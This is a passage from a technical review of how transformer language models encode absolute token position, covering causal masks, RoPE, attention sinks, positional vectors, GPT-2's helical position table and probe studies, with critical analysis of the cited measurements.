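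Wu and colleagues analyze stacked attention layers. In the second layer, each token averages over vectors that are already averages, and the first token is part of all of them. Suppose that attention is even and that each layer passes on only its averages. The first token then makes up 25% of the 4th token's vector after one layer. After two layers its share is the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or about 52%, and after three layers it is about 72%. Its share of the 100th token's vector grows more slowly over the same three layers, from 1% to about 5% to about 14%. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% at every position as the number of layers increases. This holds even if attention is uneven, as long as the weights stay within bounds.

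The theorem covers networks made only of attention layers. Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and finds that whether the first token dominates then depends on how much mixing the layers do in total. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) adds that residual connections give the last token a direct route to the output, so its influence also stays strong.

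Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the mask can produce position-dependent attention even in a network with no learned parameters, and that the resulting pattern tends to favour nearby tokens. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because Kim and colleagues describe the attention scores between hidden states, while Wu and colleagues trace how much of each original token ends up in a hidden state after many layers. A head could attend mostly to nearby positions and still pass on mostly information from the first token, if the vectors at those positions already consist largely of that information.

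Wu and colleagues then tested whether a model with only a causal mask can learn to favour any place in a sequence. Their networks had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Each input consisted of eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query. The network had to give the label of an item in the same class as the query. In training, the matching item was always either first or last, with equal probability, so looking at both ends was useful. In testing, Wu and colleagues put identical items at two places and compared the network's accuracy when the label at one place counted as correct with its accuracy when the label at the other place did.

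Networks with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned to favour both ends. Networks with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last. When the matching item was always in the middle or always at the end, networks with encodings learned to favour that place, but those with only a mask didn't. Wu and colleagues reason that if the mask simulated a positional encoding, the network could have learned to favour any place. They therefore reject the hypothesis, which they attribute to Kazemnejad and colleagues, that the mask simulates one.

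The experiment is good evidence that the mask doesn't automatically work like an encoding, but it doesn't test the construction in the theorems. That construction needs a BOS token and a feed-forward network in the first layer to turn 1/t into t. The sequences in the experiment began with an ordinary item, and the networks had no feed-forward step between their two attention layers. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a probe, so they could have missed information about position that the networks contained but hadn't learned to use when choosing items.

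Complete transformers do better on tasks that need more than a preference for the start of the sequence. Kazemnejad and colleagues' NoPE models achieved perfect or near-perfect accuracy on most tasks when tested on the short sequences they were trained on. Zuo and colleagues' indexing task tests the use of position more directly. Given the string 134504392 and the digit 4, the correct answer is 2, because two other digits come before the first 4. Models with no positional encoding learned this task with over 90% accuracy, so information that ultimately comes from the mask can reach the output as a number. However, these models were trained specifically to give the index, and they never had to count beyond nine digits.

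## Do models with rotary encodings also carry absolute position?

Decoders with rotary position embedding (RoPE) probably carry some information about absolute position. Most of the evidence comes from their attention scores, and it is strongest for the first few dozen tokens. The information likely comes from the causal mask, which models with no positional encoding also have, rather than from RoPE, which does not put it into the hidden states.

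### What the rotation cancels

Let R(m) be the matrix with which RoPE rotates a query or key at position m. Turning back by m steps and then forward by n steps is the same as turning by n − m steps, so R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n − m). The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is therefore

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(m)ᵀ R(n) k = qᵀ R(n − m) k

The two positions remain only as a difference. Written out for each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates, the same score is

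Σ |q_l| · |k_l| · cos(φ_l + (m − n)θ_l), over all pairs l

Here |q_l| and |k_l| are the lengths of the two arrows in pair l, φ_l is the angle between them before rotation, and θ_l is how far that pair turns per token.

On its own, each rotated vector depends on absolute position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes RoPE as encoding absolute position in the rotation matrices. If all of a head's keys pointed in roughly the same direction before rotation, a probe could read a token's position from the angle of its rotated key. But the model uses rotated queries and keys only to compute attention scores, and the values that reach the residual stream are unrotated, so RoPE does not write a position number into the hidden state.

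For a given q and k, the attention score depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens, but the model computes q and k from hidden states. If the hidden state of "the" at position 500 differs systematically from its hidden state at position 5, the queries and keys differ too, and the score depends indirectly on absolute position. This can't happen in the first layer, where queries and keys come straight from the embeddings. From the second layer on, whether it happens depends on what earlier layers have added to the hidden states.

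### What the mask adds

Even in the first layer, only the scores are purely relative. The softmax turns them into weights by dividing by a sum over every token up to the current one. If tokens are numbered from zero and f(d) is the score at distance d, the weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Z(i), where Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the numerator of the attention softmax depends only on distance, but the denominator, Z(i), has i + 1 terms and so depends on the query's absolute position.

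How far into a text this matters depends on the head. If the score falls by 0.1 with each token of distance, the weight that a token gives to itself is 1 for the first token, 0.24 for the fifth, 0.104 for the 25th and 0.095 for the 100th, after which it hardly changes. A head that scored all tokens equally would give each a weight of 1/t, where t is the number of tokens so far, and this keeps falling. In RoPE with the usual base of 10,000 and heads of 64 numbers, the slowest pair turns by less than 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens. A head that relied on this pair alone could give nearly the same score to a key 1,000 tokens back as to a neighbouring one, so the 1/t counter possible in models without encodings is roughly possible here too.

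Kim and colleagues looked for the combined effect of the mask and rotation. They first simulated a transformer with RoPE and no learned parameters, using random vectors as input. From the second layer on, average scores depended on distance, but keys near the start also scored differently from later keys at the same distance. This difference disappeared when they removed the mask.

They then ran Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens, averaged the scores over texts and heads, and subtracted the mean score for each distance. The remainder ranged from about −1 to 1, compared with about −10 to 10 for the full scores. Only the first layer had no remainder, as the identity predicts. If these are the scores that enter the softmax, a difference of 1 changes a token's attention weight, relative to the others, by a factor of about 2.7. Because the results are averages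 over many texts, they don't show how accurately anyone could estimate position from a single hidden state.

### Absolute position in single heads

Ruscio and colleagues measured the effect head by head in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Their texts were 64 passages from Wikipedia of 256 tokens each. For every head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of query and key positions and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first predicts the score from distance alone, with a separate free value for each distance. The second adds the query's position i and the key's position j. The measure is the improvement:

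ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance only)

The free values are important because a RoPE score is a sum of cosines and can rise and fall as distance grows. A straight line would fit it badly, and the regression might then attribute effects of distance to i and j. The method can also underestimate the effect of absolute position. Since j is i minus the distance, adding both positions only lets the regression fit a straight-line trend among pairs at the same distance. That trend would only partly capture an effect that is steep at first and then levels off, like that of the mask.

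The highest ΔR² for any head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. So in one Mistral head, absolute position explains about a quarter of the variance in the scores, in addition to what distance explains. Most heads show much less, and the averages over all heads are between 0.012 and 0.018. In Llama, random tokens gave nearly the same average as real text, so the effect isn't due to how passages typically begin.

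It is concentrated at the start of the text, as the average ΔR² for different query positions shows:

| Query position | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

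The effect weakens with longer inputs. In the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the average stayed level up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length, up to the longest inputs of 768 tokens. These are small effects on short texts, but a probe could still read position accurately, because a hidden state could contain a precise position signal that most attention heads don't use.

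### The first token as a landmark

Some of this concentration may come from the first token alone rather than from a gradual count. For queries at positions 0 to 4, five of the 15 possible pairs have the first token as their key. For queries beyond position 200, fewer than one pair in 200 does. The first token is often an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention whatever the text. A head that scored the sink differently but treated all other positions alike would still have a positive ΔR² for early queries.

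The first token is also unusual because the mask lets it attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its hidden state in any layer. Llama and Mistral always start with the same BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues compared eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and found that the first token's hidden state was identical across prompts at every layer they measured. By the middle layers, it was also about 14 times as long as a typical hidden state.

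The first token doesn't have to be BOS for this to happen. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed LLaMa-7B every item in its vocabulary, each alone as the first token. The great majority developed hidden states with very large norms in the middle layers. GPT-2 can recognise the first token by its position vector, but RoPE models have no such vector, so Ning and colleagues infer that LLaMa must have learned a more complicated way. It may rely on the causal mask, which makes the first token the only one whose attention output consists entirely of its own value. Whatever the mechanism, LLaMa-7B represents at least one fact about absolute position, namely whether a token comes first.

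The sink depends on the token as well as the position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, one head gave BOS 92% of its attention on average, although position 0 still received 59% in another head. With an uncommon token at position 0 instead of BOS, every head gave that position less than 5% of its attention. In Qwen, which doesn't add a BOS token automatically, whatever token comes first becomes the sink.

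RoPE doesn't prevent the first token from influencing later ones. Wu and colleagues analysed a simplified head with a single pair of coordinates and found that RoPE makes attention weights fall with distance, but only slowly. The causal mask's bias toward early tokens grows over several layers and counteracts this decline.

A sink could even extend the range over which later tokens can estimate their position. Suppose that a head gives the sink as much weight as 1,000 ordinary tokens and scores all other tokens equally. At the tth token, the sink's share of attention is

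1000 / (999 + t)

This share is 0.91 at the 100th token, 0.50 at the 1,000th and 0.09 at the 10,000th. Unlike a plain 1/t counter, it changes most over hundreds and thousands of tokens. Because the sink's hidden state is the same in every text that starts with BOS, later layers could in principle detect how much of it an average contains. The measurements of Ruscio and colleagues don't show whether trained models use sinks this way.

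They did test how much BOS contributes to the effect in attention scores, by replacing its embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random vocabulary item. They removed the causal mask for this test to isolate the part of the effect that they attribute to the residual stream. For queries at the first five positions, ΔR² fell from 0.115 to 0.068, a drop of about 40%. With the mask in place, ΔR² was 0.288, so the drop is about a sixth of the full early effect.

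Removing the mask also lets the first token attend to the whole text, so its hidden states no longer depend on its own embedding alone. The experiment therefore shows that the BOS embedding matters, but it doesn't directly test the closed computation supposed to explain why. Ruscio and colleagues also left BOS in place and replaced the first token's hidden state at every layer with an average from the middle of the text. This raised ΔR² by 28% instead of lowering it. They attribute the increase to variation between prompts introduced by the replacement. They leave the other 60% of the early residual-stream component unexplained.

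### How much is due to the mask?

To separate the mask's contribution from the residual stream's, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask at every layer and measured ΔR² again. The average ΔR² fell to 35% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the lost portion to the denominator Z(i) and the rest to position information in the residual stream. But the models were trained with the mask, and removing it changes every hidden state after the first layer, so some of the drop could come from this disruption.

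The attribution also has a problem, because the paper defines ΔR² on scores, before the softmax, and the denominator enters only in the softmax. Z(i) therefore can't change the scores in its own layer, though it can change the attention weights, and through them the hidden states and the scores in later layers. If the measurements follow the definition, both components come from the hidden states, and removing the mask shows how much the position information in those states depends on the mask. This would be fairly direct evidence that the mask puts absolute position into the hidden states of RoPE models.

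One result suggests that some of the measurements didn't follow the definition. Removing the mask can't change any score in the first layer, because the queries and keys come from the embeddings, so ΔR² should stay the same. Yet Ruscio and colleagues report that it fell to about half in Mistral's layer 0. Using attention weights instead of scores could explain the drop. But weights can depend on absolute position through the denominator alone, so a positive ΔR² would then not show that the hidden states contain any position information.

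The size of the residual-stream component is also uncertain. For Mistral, it is 12% in the table of averages over all heads but 66% in the table of layer-by-layer shares. Different averaging methods can't explain this gap, because the overall share is a weighted average of the layer shares and must fall within their range, which is about 50% to 90% for Mistral. The other models have the same problem. Llama's share is 35% overall but 50–70% in each layer, and Qwen's is 9% overall but 15–30% in each layer.

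In all these figures, the average effect shrinks without the mask, but they don't support a particular division of the effect between the mask and the residual stream. They are also weak support for the paper's conclusion that Mistral's sliding-window attention lets position information build up through the layers, because the inputs were 256 tokens long and a window longer than that makes no difference.

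### RoPE without a causal mask

Encoders offer a cleaner way to separate the two sources, because they have no causal mask. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, chose them for this reason. They trained three six-layer encoders on about 22 billion tokens of web text, one with RoPE, one with a learned bias for each range of distances, as in T5, and one with learned absolute position vectors. They then fitted linear probes to the hidden states for 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested them on another 100. The R² for absolute position was:

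| Layer | RoPE | Distance bias | Absolute vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On 512-token inputs, the best RoPE layer's R² of 0.32 corresponds to a typical error of about 122 tokens, compared with about 148 for always guessing the midpoint. The weak position signal may come from the ends of the input, because tokens near the start have few neighbours on one side and a special token marks each end.

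Lequeu and colleagues also divided the documents into segments at line breaks and sentence-ending punctuation, and used two more probes to test for position relative to these segments. The first predicted the number of the segment a token belongs to. Its R² on the RoPE encoder was 0.06–0.30, much the same as for absolute position. The second predicted how far through its segment a token is. Its R² was 0.29–0.73, and in the middle layers it came close to the result for the encoder with absolute vectors. A RoPE encoder thus contains useful information about progress through a sentence but little about progress through a document.

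The sentence result may not carry over to decoders. The probe predicts what fraction of the segment lies before the token, which depends on where the segment ends. An encoder can attend to the end, but a decoder would have to predict it. Lequeu and colleagues also trained an encoder with separate coordinates for position and meaning. A probe for progress through a segment worked just as well on the meaning coordinates alone, with an R² of up to 0.76, but reached only 0.06 on the position coordinates. The probe therefore seems to rely on grammar and wording rather than a token count.

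Even with absolute position vectors, little position information remained in the last layer. In the same encoder with separate coordinates, position could be read up to the last layer when the model predicted hidden words from the meaning coordinates alone, but R² fell sharply in that layer when it used all the coordinates. Probes on decoders without positional encodings also lost accuracy in the final layers. These results suggest that predicting words tends to displace position information.

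### Do RoPE decoders form position representations?

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, claim that transformers with RoPE tend not to form the latent position representations that appear in models with additive encodings or no encodings. They trained six-layer decoders on synthetic tasks, one of which was to classify the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence. The RoPE model learned this task fastest and most accurately, while a model without encodings failed. They also switched off one head at a time. In the RoPE model, switching off one particular first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while switching off any other head made almost no difference. They argue that RoPE concentrates positional processing in one early head and that this explains the lack of latent position representations.

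The ablation is good evidence about which head the model depends on for this task, but much weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. The task requires the distance between two words, which RoPE supplies directly, so training did not push the model to develop an absolute count. But the decoder also has a causal mask. In the untrained network that Chi and colleagues studied, the mask made the size of the attention output vary with position. RoPE would hardly change this, because rotating random queries and keys leaves their scores as close to zero as before. A nonlinear probe might therefore recover some position from these models even if training did nothing to encourage it.

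Measurements on Llama 2, a large decoder that uses RoPE, point to a small absolute component. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged hidden states at each position over 6,400 texts, which removes most of what is specific to any one text. They then divided the size of the component that varies with position by the size of the hidden states, after subtracting the overall mean from both. The ratio was 0.76–0.84 in GPT-2, which has learned position vectors, and 0.07–0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the type of text. Even at a ratio of 0.07, position could be read precisely if little else varies in the same directions.

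Ning and colleagues computed similar averages for LLaMa-7B over 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. Early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. This pattern fits the decline in attention scores that Ruscio and colleagues found, and Ning and colleagues say they can't tell whether it comes from RoPE, from attention averaging over more and more tokens, or from both. Averaging only 64 passages could also leave enough noise to hide differences between later positions.

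### The missing probe

The results are compatible if RoPE supplies distances and the causal mask supplies most of the absolute position. Encoders with RoPE would then have little absolute position because they lack the mask. Decoders would have more, especially near the start, where each additional token changes an average the most. Gu and colleagues' claim would hold in a narrower form, that a model with RoPE has less need to build up an absolute count because it can get distances without one.

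A linear probe for token position on a current RoPE decoder would test this directly, but no published study appears to report the accuracy of one. Ruscio and colleagues came closest. In Llama-3.2-1B, they removed the direction in the hidden state that best predicts position in a linear fit. This reduced ΔR² by only 3%, compared with 17% when they switched off 52 random heads, which shows that the effect on attention doesn't depend on that one direction. The direction could still predict position well, but they don't report how well it does. Other researchers have found single channels that track position in RoPE models.

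*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) fits linear probes to RoPE decoders, at layer 15 of 30, but the probes predict an item's place in a list rather than its token position. Each prompt lists 20 objects and the boxes they are in. The items all follow the same short template, so the 12th item begins at nearly the same token in every prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by using either the item's number or its approximate token position.

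A better test would use ordinary text of several thousand tokens, taken from random points in documents so that the probe can't infer position from openings and headings. It would compare linear and ReLU probes at every layer and report errors separately for early and late tokens. The first 25 tokens make up about 2% of a 1,024-token text, so a signal confined to them would barely raise the overall R². If a linear probe still reached a high R², the hidden states would have to contain much more information about absolute position than the attention measurements show.

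## In what form is position stored in the activations?

In several models, the hidden states at different positions have different averages, and these averages lie along a smooth curve. The shape of the curve largely determines whether a linear probe can read a token's position. A model can also contain position information that doesn't change the averages, such as the shrinking variance in Chi and colleagues' untrained network. A linear probe can't read this information.

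### Separating position from content

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, find these averages with simple arithmetic. As Song and Zhong did with GPT-2 and Llama 2, they average the hidden states at position t over many texts, separately for each layer. The result is the positional vector for t. Subtracting it from a single hidden state leaves the part that depends on content:

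content vector = hidden state − positional vector

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates, and that three texts give these values:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 5) | (4, 0) |
| Text B | (4, 1) | (6, 3) |
| Text C | (3, 3) | (5, 0) |
| Average | (3, 3) | (5, 1) |

The positional vectors are (3, 3) at position 1 and (5, 1) at position 2, so text A's content vector at position 1 is (2, 5) − (3, 3) = (−1, 2). Dong and colleagues also split each positional vector into the mean over all positions, here (4, 2), and an offset from that mean, which is the only part that differs between positions. The offset is (−1, 1) at position 1 and (1, −1) at position 2.

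Three texts would be far too few in practice, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts. Averaging 64 texts would reduce the noise to an eighth of the size of a typical content vector, and the 32,000 samples that Dong and colleagues used reduce it to about 1/180.

A probe may be unable to locate a single token even when the positional vectors are precise. In the example, the averages differ most in the first coordinate minus the second, which is 0 at position 1 and 4 at position 2. But for text B this difference is 3 at both positions, because a change in content cancels the change in position.

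### How positional vectors form

Dong and colleagues studied six variants of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that originally used RoPE. The variants had different positional encodings or attention windows, and each was trained on another 50 billion tokens with a context of 2,048 tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread fairly evenly over all positions. Three larger RoPE models, Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, showed the same pattern in their first layer.

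To produce distinct positional vectors from ordinary tokens, a head has to favour some tokens over others. If it weights them equally and their values have the same mean at every position, an average of 100 values has the same mean as an average of ten, and only its variance is smaller. Suppose that each token has a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the head uses this number as both the attention score and the value. The first token can attend only to itself, so the head's output averages 0. At the second token, the head gives more weight to the larger of two numbers, and the output averages about 0.36. This average approaches 1 as the text goes on and is already close to 1 by the 100th token. Dong and colleagues simulated a head of this kind, with and without RoPE, and found the same steep rise and levelling off.

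A BOS token at the start of every text would also produce distinct positional vectors, even if the head attended equally to all tokens up to the current position t, because the BOS token's share of the head's output falls as 1/t.

Later layers seem to spread this early difference along the text. In a variant that had no position encodings and let each token attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by about 512 with each layer after the first. At that rate, it takes about five layers to cover the whole context.

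To test how much later positions depend on the first four tokens, Dong and colleagues removed different components of those tokens from the attention computation. They then recalculated the positional vectors of all tokens after the 256th and measured their cosine similarity to the original ones:

| Removed from tokens 1–4 | NoPE similarity | NoPE perplexity | RoPE similarity | RoPE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
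| Nothing | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
| Positional vector | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Offset only | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Content vector | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |

Removing the positional vectors of tokens 4 to 256 had much less effect than removing those of the first few tokens, with similarities of 0.91 for NoPE and 0.99 for RoPE.

Surprisingly, removing the whole positional vector harms the RoPE model less than removing only the offset. This may be because the first tokens are attention sinks. When only the offset is removed, these tokens still contain the mean vector, and later tokens take in a large amount of it because they attend strongly to the sinks. This could disrupt the model whether or not it needs the position information in the offset.

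The similarity of 0.85 also doesn't show that later tokens keep most of their position information. Cosine similarity compares whole positional vectors, including the mean that all positions share, so vectors for different positions can also have a high similarity. In the two-coordinate example, the similarity between the vectors for positions 1 and 2 is 0.83.

The almost complete change in the NoPE model may partly result from converting it from RoPE. When Dong and colleagues trained a NoPE model from scratch and removed the positional vectors of its first four tokens, the similarity fell only to 0.69. Perplexity still rose from 11 to 264, so that model also depends heavily on the start of the text.

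### Beyond the trained length

Dong and colleagues then gave the TinyLlama variants texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the trained length. In most variants, the positional vectors beyond 2,048 tokens quickly became unlike any from training, and predictions got worse. On a collection of books, the NoPE model's perplexity rose from 11.9 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. Attention to the first token also dropped sharply.

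Two variants, RoPE with a 512-token window and no positional encoding with an 80-token window, kept both their positional vectors and their perplexity stable. In the second, information can travel at most 80 tokens per layer, so across TinyLlama's 22 layers, nothing from the first token reaches beyond about 1,760 places. All later tokens have the same positional vector. The variant stays stable because this vector already occurred in training, but the vector doesn't distinguish one late position from another.

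Some methods let a model read longer texts without further training. Dong and colleagues found that these methods work by stretching the sequence of positional vectors. One method, dynamic NTK, slows RoPE's rotations. On texts of 4,096 tokens, it stretched the sequence by a factor of 2.05, so the 4,000th token had roughly the vector that the 1,950th had in the original model. A position probe trained on the original model would presumably place the 4,000th token near position 1,950.

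They also stretched the positional vectors directly. In the fourth layer of the NoPE model, they replaced every positional vector after the first four with one interpolated for twice the length and scaled up by 10%. Perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.6 at 4,096 tokens, but rose from 11.9 to 13.5 at 2,048 tokens. The text and the content vectors in that layer stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on the positional vectors.

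### GPT-2's position table

GPT-2 gets its first positional vectors from a learned table, which in GPT-2 small has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied principal component analysis to the table, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most. Three directions account for about 90% of the variance between rows, and in these directions the rows form a helix. Of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined, all but GPT-2 XL have a clear helix.

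The helix is less regular at the start. In OpenAI's versions, the first 100 rows lie partly outside the three main directions and are spaced further apart than later rows, so the model distinguishes early positions more sharply. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these three directions. Adding a position vector to a token embedding therefore mixes the two only slightly, and a probe can look for position in the three directions, which contain little information about content.

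It is unclear why training produces a helix. If positions lay along a long straight line, later position vectors would be much longer than earlier ones, and layer normalization would remove most of that difference. Readers of Yedidia's post suggest that a curled line can keep positions apart while staying fairly close to the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the length of GPT-2's position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this explanation.

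### Finding the previous token

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. It needs relative positions, but GPT-2's table contains only absolute ones. If position were stored as a number, the head could find the relative position by subtraction, as in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction.

On a circle, rotation does the same job. Suppose that position t is stored as

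(cos tθ, sin tθ)

Rotating this vector back by θ gives the vector for position t − 1, whatever t is. A head can include this rotation in its query matrix. The score for a key at position i is then

cos((t − 1 − i)θ)

which is highest at the previous token. Rotating by 5θ would find the token five places back. The same matrix works throughout the text because each step along the circle is the same rotation. On a helix, the circular part can work in this way.

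However, neighbouring tokens score almost equally. If a full turn takes 500 tokens, the previous token scores 1 and the tokens on either side of it score 0.99992. To give the previous token even 2.7 times the weight of each neighbour, the head would have to multiply all scores by about 12,700.

The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small use a more robust method. Their queries point along the curve instead of at one place on it, so scores rise steadily with position near the current token. On the same circle, neighbouring scores would differ by about 0.0126, roughly 160 times as much as before. The causal mask excludes later tokens, so the current token would have the highest score. But these heads also lower the score of any key that matches the query's own token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

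These heads don't need the exact index from the table. If every group of ten neighbouring rows is replaced by its average, GPT-2 small's main previous-token heads still attend to almost the same tokens, because early attention layers add further position information from the causal mask. After these layers, the positional vectors still form a helix, but a different one from the table's.

### A second position code in GPT-2

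In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used the average attention between pairs of vocabulary items to predict what each head in GPT-2 small adds to the residual stream. This prediction ignores word order. Of the seven heads that deviated most from it, five write absolute position, four in the second layer and one in the third.

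To isolate position, Adler and colleagues took a head's output at each occurrence of a token and subtracted the head's average output for that token. They then predicted the token's position from the remainder using ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. R² was about 0.67, and about 0 when they shuffled the positions. For positions 8 to 191, the range they describe, this means a typical error of about 30 tokens, compared with 53 for always guessing the midpoint.

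The five heads' outputs can be partly predicted from GPT-2's position table. Multiplying each row of the table by one fixed matrix per head accounted for 61–67% of the variance in what the heads wrote. But only 0.2–19% of the variance in the position-dependent part of their output lay in the ten directions that contain nearly all of the table's own variance. The heads therefore write a second version of the position code, mostly in directions the table barely uses.

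Three of the five heads attend almost entirely to BOS. Its value is the same wherever the query is, so these heads can't copy a position from it, but they can vary how much attention they give it. In one of them, the query's position vector predicts this amount with an R² of 0.996. This resembles the 1/t counter, except that the position table controls the attention.

The main coordinate of these three heads' output changes steadily from one sign to the other over the course of the text. The output vector is shortest in the middle of the text and grows towards both ends, so its length is a poor guide to position, but a linear probe can use the sign. A second coordinate makes the path curve, and this unevenness may explain why the linear probe reached only 0.67, even though a smooth function of position accounted for 90–99% of the variance in the heads' outputs.

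When Adler and colleagues removed the second code from the five heads' outputs, the model's loss rose by 0.0117. Removing the same directions from other heads in the second layer raised it by only 0.0003. The effect is small, but it suggests that later layers use the second code, especially since the original position vectors were still in the residual stream. The increase in loss was largest for tokens inside numbers.

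These figures describe the outputs of five heads, so a probe on the whole residual stream could do better or worse. They also depend on GPT-2 having a position table. Adler and colleagues found no similar group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B, which uses RoPE.

### Neurons that respond to position

Single neurons in the feed-forward networks can also indicate position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models with learned position vectors and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons are ReLU units, so each is either active or exactly zero. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between its activity and position, which measures how much one tells about the other:

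I = (1/T) · Σ [f(t) · log(f(t)/f) + (1 − f(t)) · log((1 − f(t))/(1 − f))], over all positions t

Here f(t) is how often the neuron is active at position t, f is how often it is active overall, and T is 2,048. A neuron that is equally active at every position scores 0. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of the positions and never in the second half scores 0.69.

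Voita and colleagues counted neurons that scored above 0.05 as positional. This threshold can miss neurons that specialise in the very start of a text. A neuron active at exactly the first 17 positions would score only 0.048, even though it would detect those positions perfectly.

Some of these neurons act as thresholds, active before a certain position and silent after it, or the reverse. Others switch on and off several times over the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of these oscillating neurons have similar patterns, shifted to different positions in the text. Together they cover all positions, and none is redundant.

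Oscillating neurons were the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models track absolute position less precisely. That is plausible, but a model could also spread a precise signal over many neurons that each depend only weakly on position. This test would miss such neurons.

They also trained two 125-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens of web text, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them still developed strongly positional neurons, including threshold neurons, but no oscillating ones. In the model with position vectors, oscillating neurons appeared between 150,000 and 300,000 training steps, so longer training might have produced them in the other model too.

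### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe depends on how each coordinate of the hidden state rises or falls with position on average. If the positional vectors are identical at every position, no coordinate has such a trend, and the best linear probe predicts the midpoint for every token. Distinct positional vectors are therefore necessary for a linear probe to work, but not sufficient, because the curve they form may loop or bunch up.

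For each of several simple codes, the table gives the highest R² a linear probe could reach if position were stored only in that code and content added no noise. The values are for a text of 1,024 tokens, with every position sampled equally often.

| How position is stored | Best linear R² | What a nonlinear probe could add |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Ten evenly spaced threshold neurons | 0.99 | Nothing |
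| One turn of a circle | 0.61 | Almost exact position |
| Four turns of a circle | 0.04 | Position within a turn, but not which turn |
| The number 1/t | 0.06 | Exact position |
| Variance, with random signs | 0 | An estimate of position |

The figure for 1/t is low because its points, though all on a straight line, are very unevenly spaced. Half of the line lies between the first token and the second, while the last 500 tokens occupy about a thousandth of it. A linear probe trained to predict 1/t instead of t would be perfectly accurate.

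Real hidden states can combine several of these codes. A helix combines circular motion with steady movement along an axis, so a linear probe can read position from the movement along the axis alone. Sinusoidal encodings contain many circles, and over a short text the slowest ones trace arcs that are almost straight. A linear probe can therefore predict position well even when each individual coordinate predicts it poorly.

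Comparing different probes on the same hidden states can narrow down the form. If a linear probe fails to predict the position t but succeeds with 1/t or the logarithm of t, the positions probably lie along a line with uneven spacing. If only a ReLU probe succeeds, averaging the hidden states at each position over many texts can help distinguish a looping curve from a signal in the variance. A curve remains after averaging, while a variance signal with random signs disappears.

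## How precise is the position signal, and does it last over long contexts?

Position signals that come from the causal mask become less precise as a text gets longer. If a single number such as 1/t, where t is the token's position, is stored in a common 16-bit format, some neighbouring tokens start to share the same value at about the 190th token, though the number could still give a rough estimate of position at the 100,000th. It is unknown whether the hidden states of current models contain even a rough estimate that far into a text, because nearly all published measurements of absolute position stop at about 2,000 tokens.

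### Why 1/t gets harder to read

The BOS counter in Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof stores position as 1/t. From one token to the next, this value changes by

1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)) ≈ 1/t²

In proportion to the value itself, the change is about 1/t, which is 1% at the 100th token and 0.001% at the 100,000th.
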